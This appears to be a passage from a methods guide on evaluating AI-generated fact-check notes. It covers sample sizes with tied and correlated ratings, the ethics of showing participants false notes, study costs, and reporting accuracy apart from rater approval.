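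The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call *power*. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that none are ties. In Li and Bakker's trial on X, raters gave both notes the same rating in 71% of comparisons, so the last column shows how many comparisons a study would need with the same share of ties.

| True win rate | Non-tied comparisons needed | All comparisons, if 71% are ties |
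|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 16,900 |
| 55% | 780 | 2,700 |
| 60% | 190 | 670 |
| 70% | 47 | 160 |

Making raters choose a winner removes ties, but raters with no preference may choose at random, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Removing ties doesn't help if most raters have no preference.

If each rater makes m comparisons, and any two by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number of comparisons grows further, by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. GitSearch had two raters with 50 posts each. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the factor would be 3.45, and the 100 comparisons between two systems would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

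In Li and Bakker's data, about 6,370 comparisons between generated and human notes were not ties. If these had all been independent, the standard error of the log-odds would have been about 0.025. Li and Bakker calculated 0.035 after allowing for repeated judgments by the same raters. The variance was therefore about 1.9 times as large, so the 6,370 comparisons were worth roughly 3,300 independent ones. At that rate, detecting a 55% win rate would take about 5,200 comparisons, including ties.

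Even this is optimistic, because the standard error accounts for overlap between raters but not for many people judging the same notes. Recruiting more raters and writing more notes is usually better than collecting more ratings from the same people on the same notes.

### False notes and costs

Researchers shouldn't post deliberately false notes on X, where readers haven't agreed to take part and may never see a correction. In a closed experiment, researchers should tell participants beforehand that some notes may be wrong. Afterwards, they should show participants each false note they read again, with a correction and a source. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a wrong verdict can change trust substantially, so it is worth asking participants again after the correction to check that it worked.

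If a study tests beliefs a week after participants read a false note, correcting the note immediately spoils the later measurement, but waiting leaves them misinformed for a week. Researchers can avoid this by using only true notes in the delayed part of the study, or they can use notes about invented towns and people, about which a false belief does little harm. False health advice is too risky for either part, since somebody might act on it before reading the correction.

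The rating experiment is fairly cheap. He and colleagues paid participants $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, 2,700 comparisons of 40 seconds each would require 90 people and cost $360 before recruitment fees. If opening the sources raised the time per comparison to four minutes, the same number of comparisons would require 540 people and cost $2,160.

Searches can also be cheap, depending on the checker. At the $7 per 1,000 searches that He and colleagues paid, checking 1,000 long answers would cost about $22 with EAVer and $750 with SAFE, not counting the cost of running the models.

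Human checking probably takes the most time. If 500 notes contain four claims each, and two people spend five minutes on every claim, the work takes 333 hours. If an automatic checker flags 200 of the 2,000 claims, and two people review only those and a random 300 of the rest, it takes 83 hours. Reviewing fewer claims is reasonable if the aim is to estimate a system's error rate, but it will miss some errors in the unreviewed claims.

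### Reporting the results

A score that blends accuracy and persuasiveness can rank a less accurate system higher. Suppose 98% of one system's notes are accurate and raters approve 60% of them, while 88% of another's are accurate and raters approve 80%. The averages are 79 and 84, so the second system ranks higher even though its rate of inaccurate notes is six times the first's. Giving accuracy enough extra weight would reverse the order, and no statistical method can determine which weights are right. Reporting the two figures separately lets readers see the trade-off.

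| Question | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Are the notes true? | Precision, the share of notes with any false claim and the share with a false conclusion |
| Do they cover what matters? | Weighted recall, with the reference facts and their weights |
| Can raters tell true notes from false ones? | Approval of all four types of note, plus d′ and c with intervals |
| Are readers better informed? | Belief in true and false posts with and without notes, at once and later |
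| How reliable are the figures? | Numbers of raters, posts and ties, and how often checkers agreed |

Researchers should report accuracy separately for abstract and enumerated notes, because longer lists can raise the share of notes with any false claim even if precision stays the same. They should also report how many posts each system declined to answer, since a system that writes only about easy posts can be very accurate and still be of little use.

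The safest way to produce a single ranking is to set a minimum accuracy in advance, much as HealthNotes did for individual notes, and compare approval only among the systems that reach it, using the same posts for every system.
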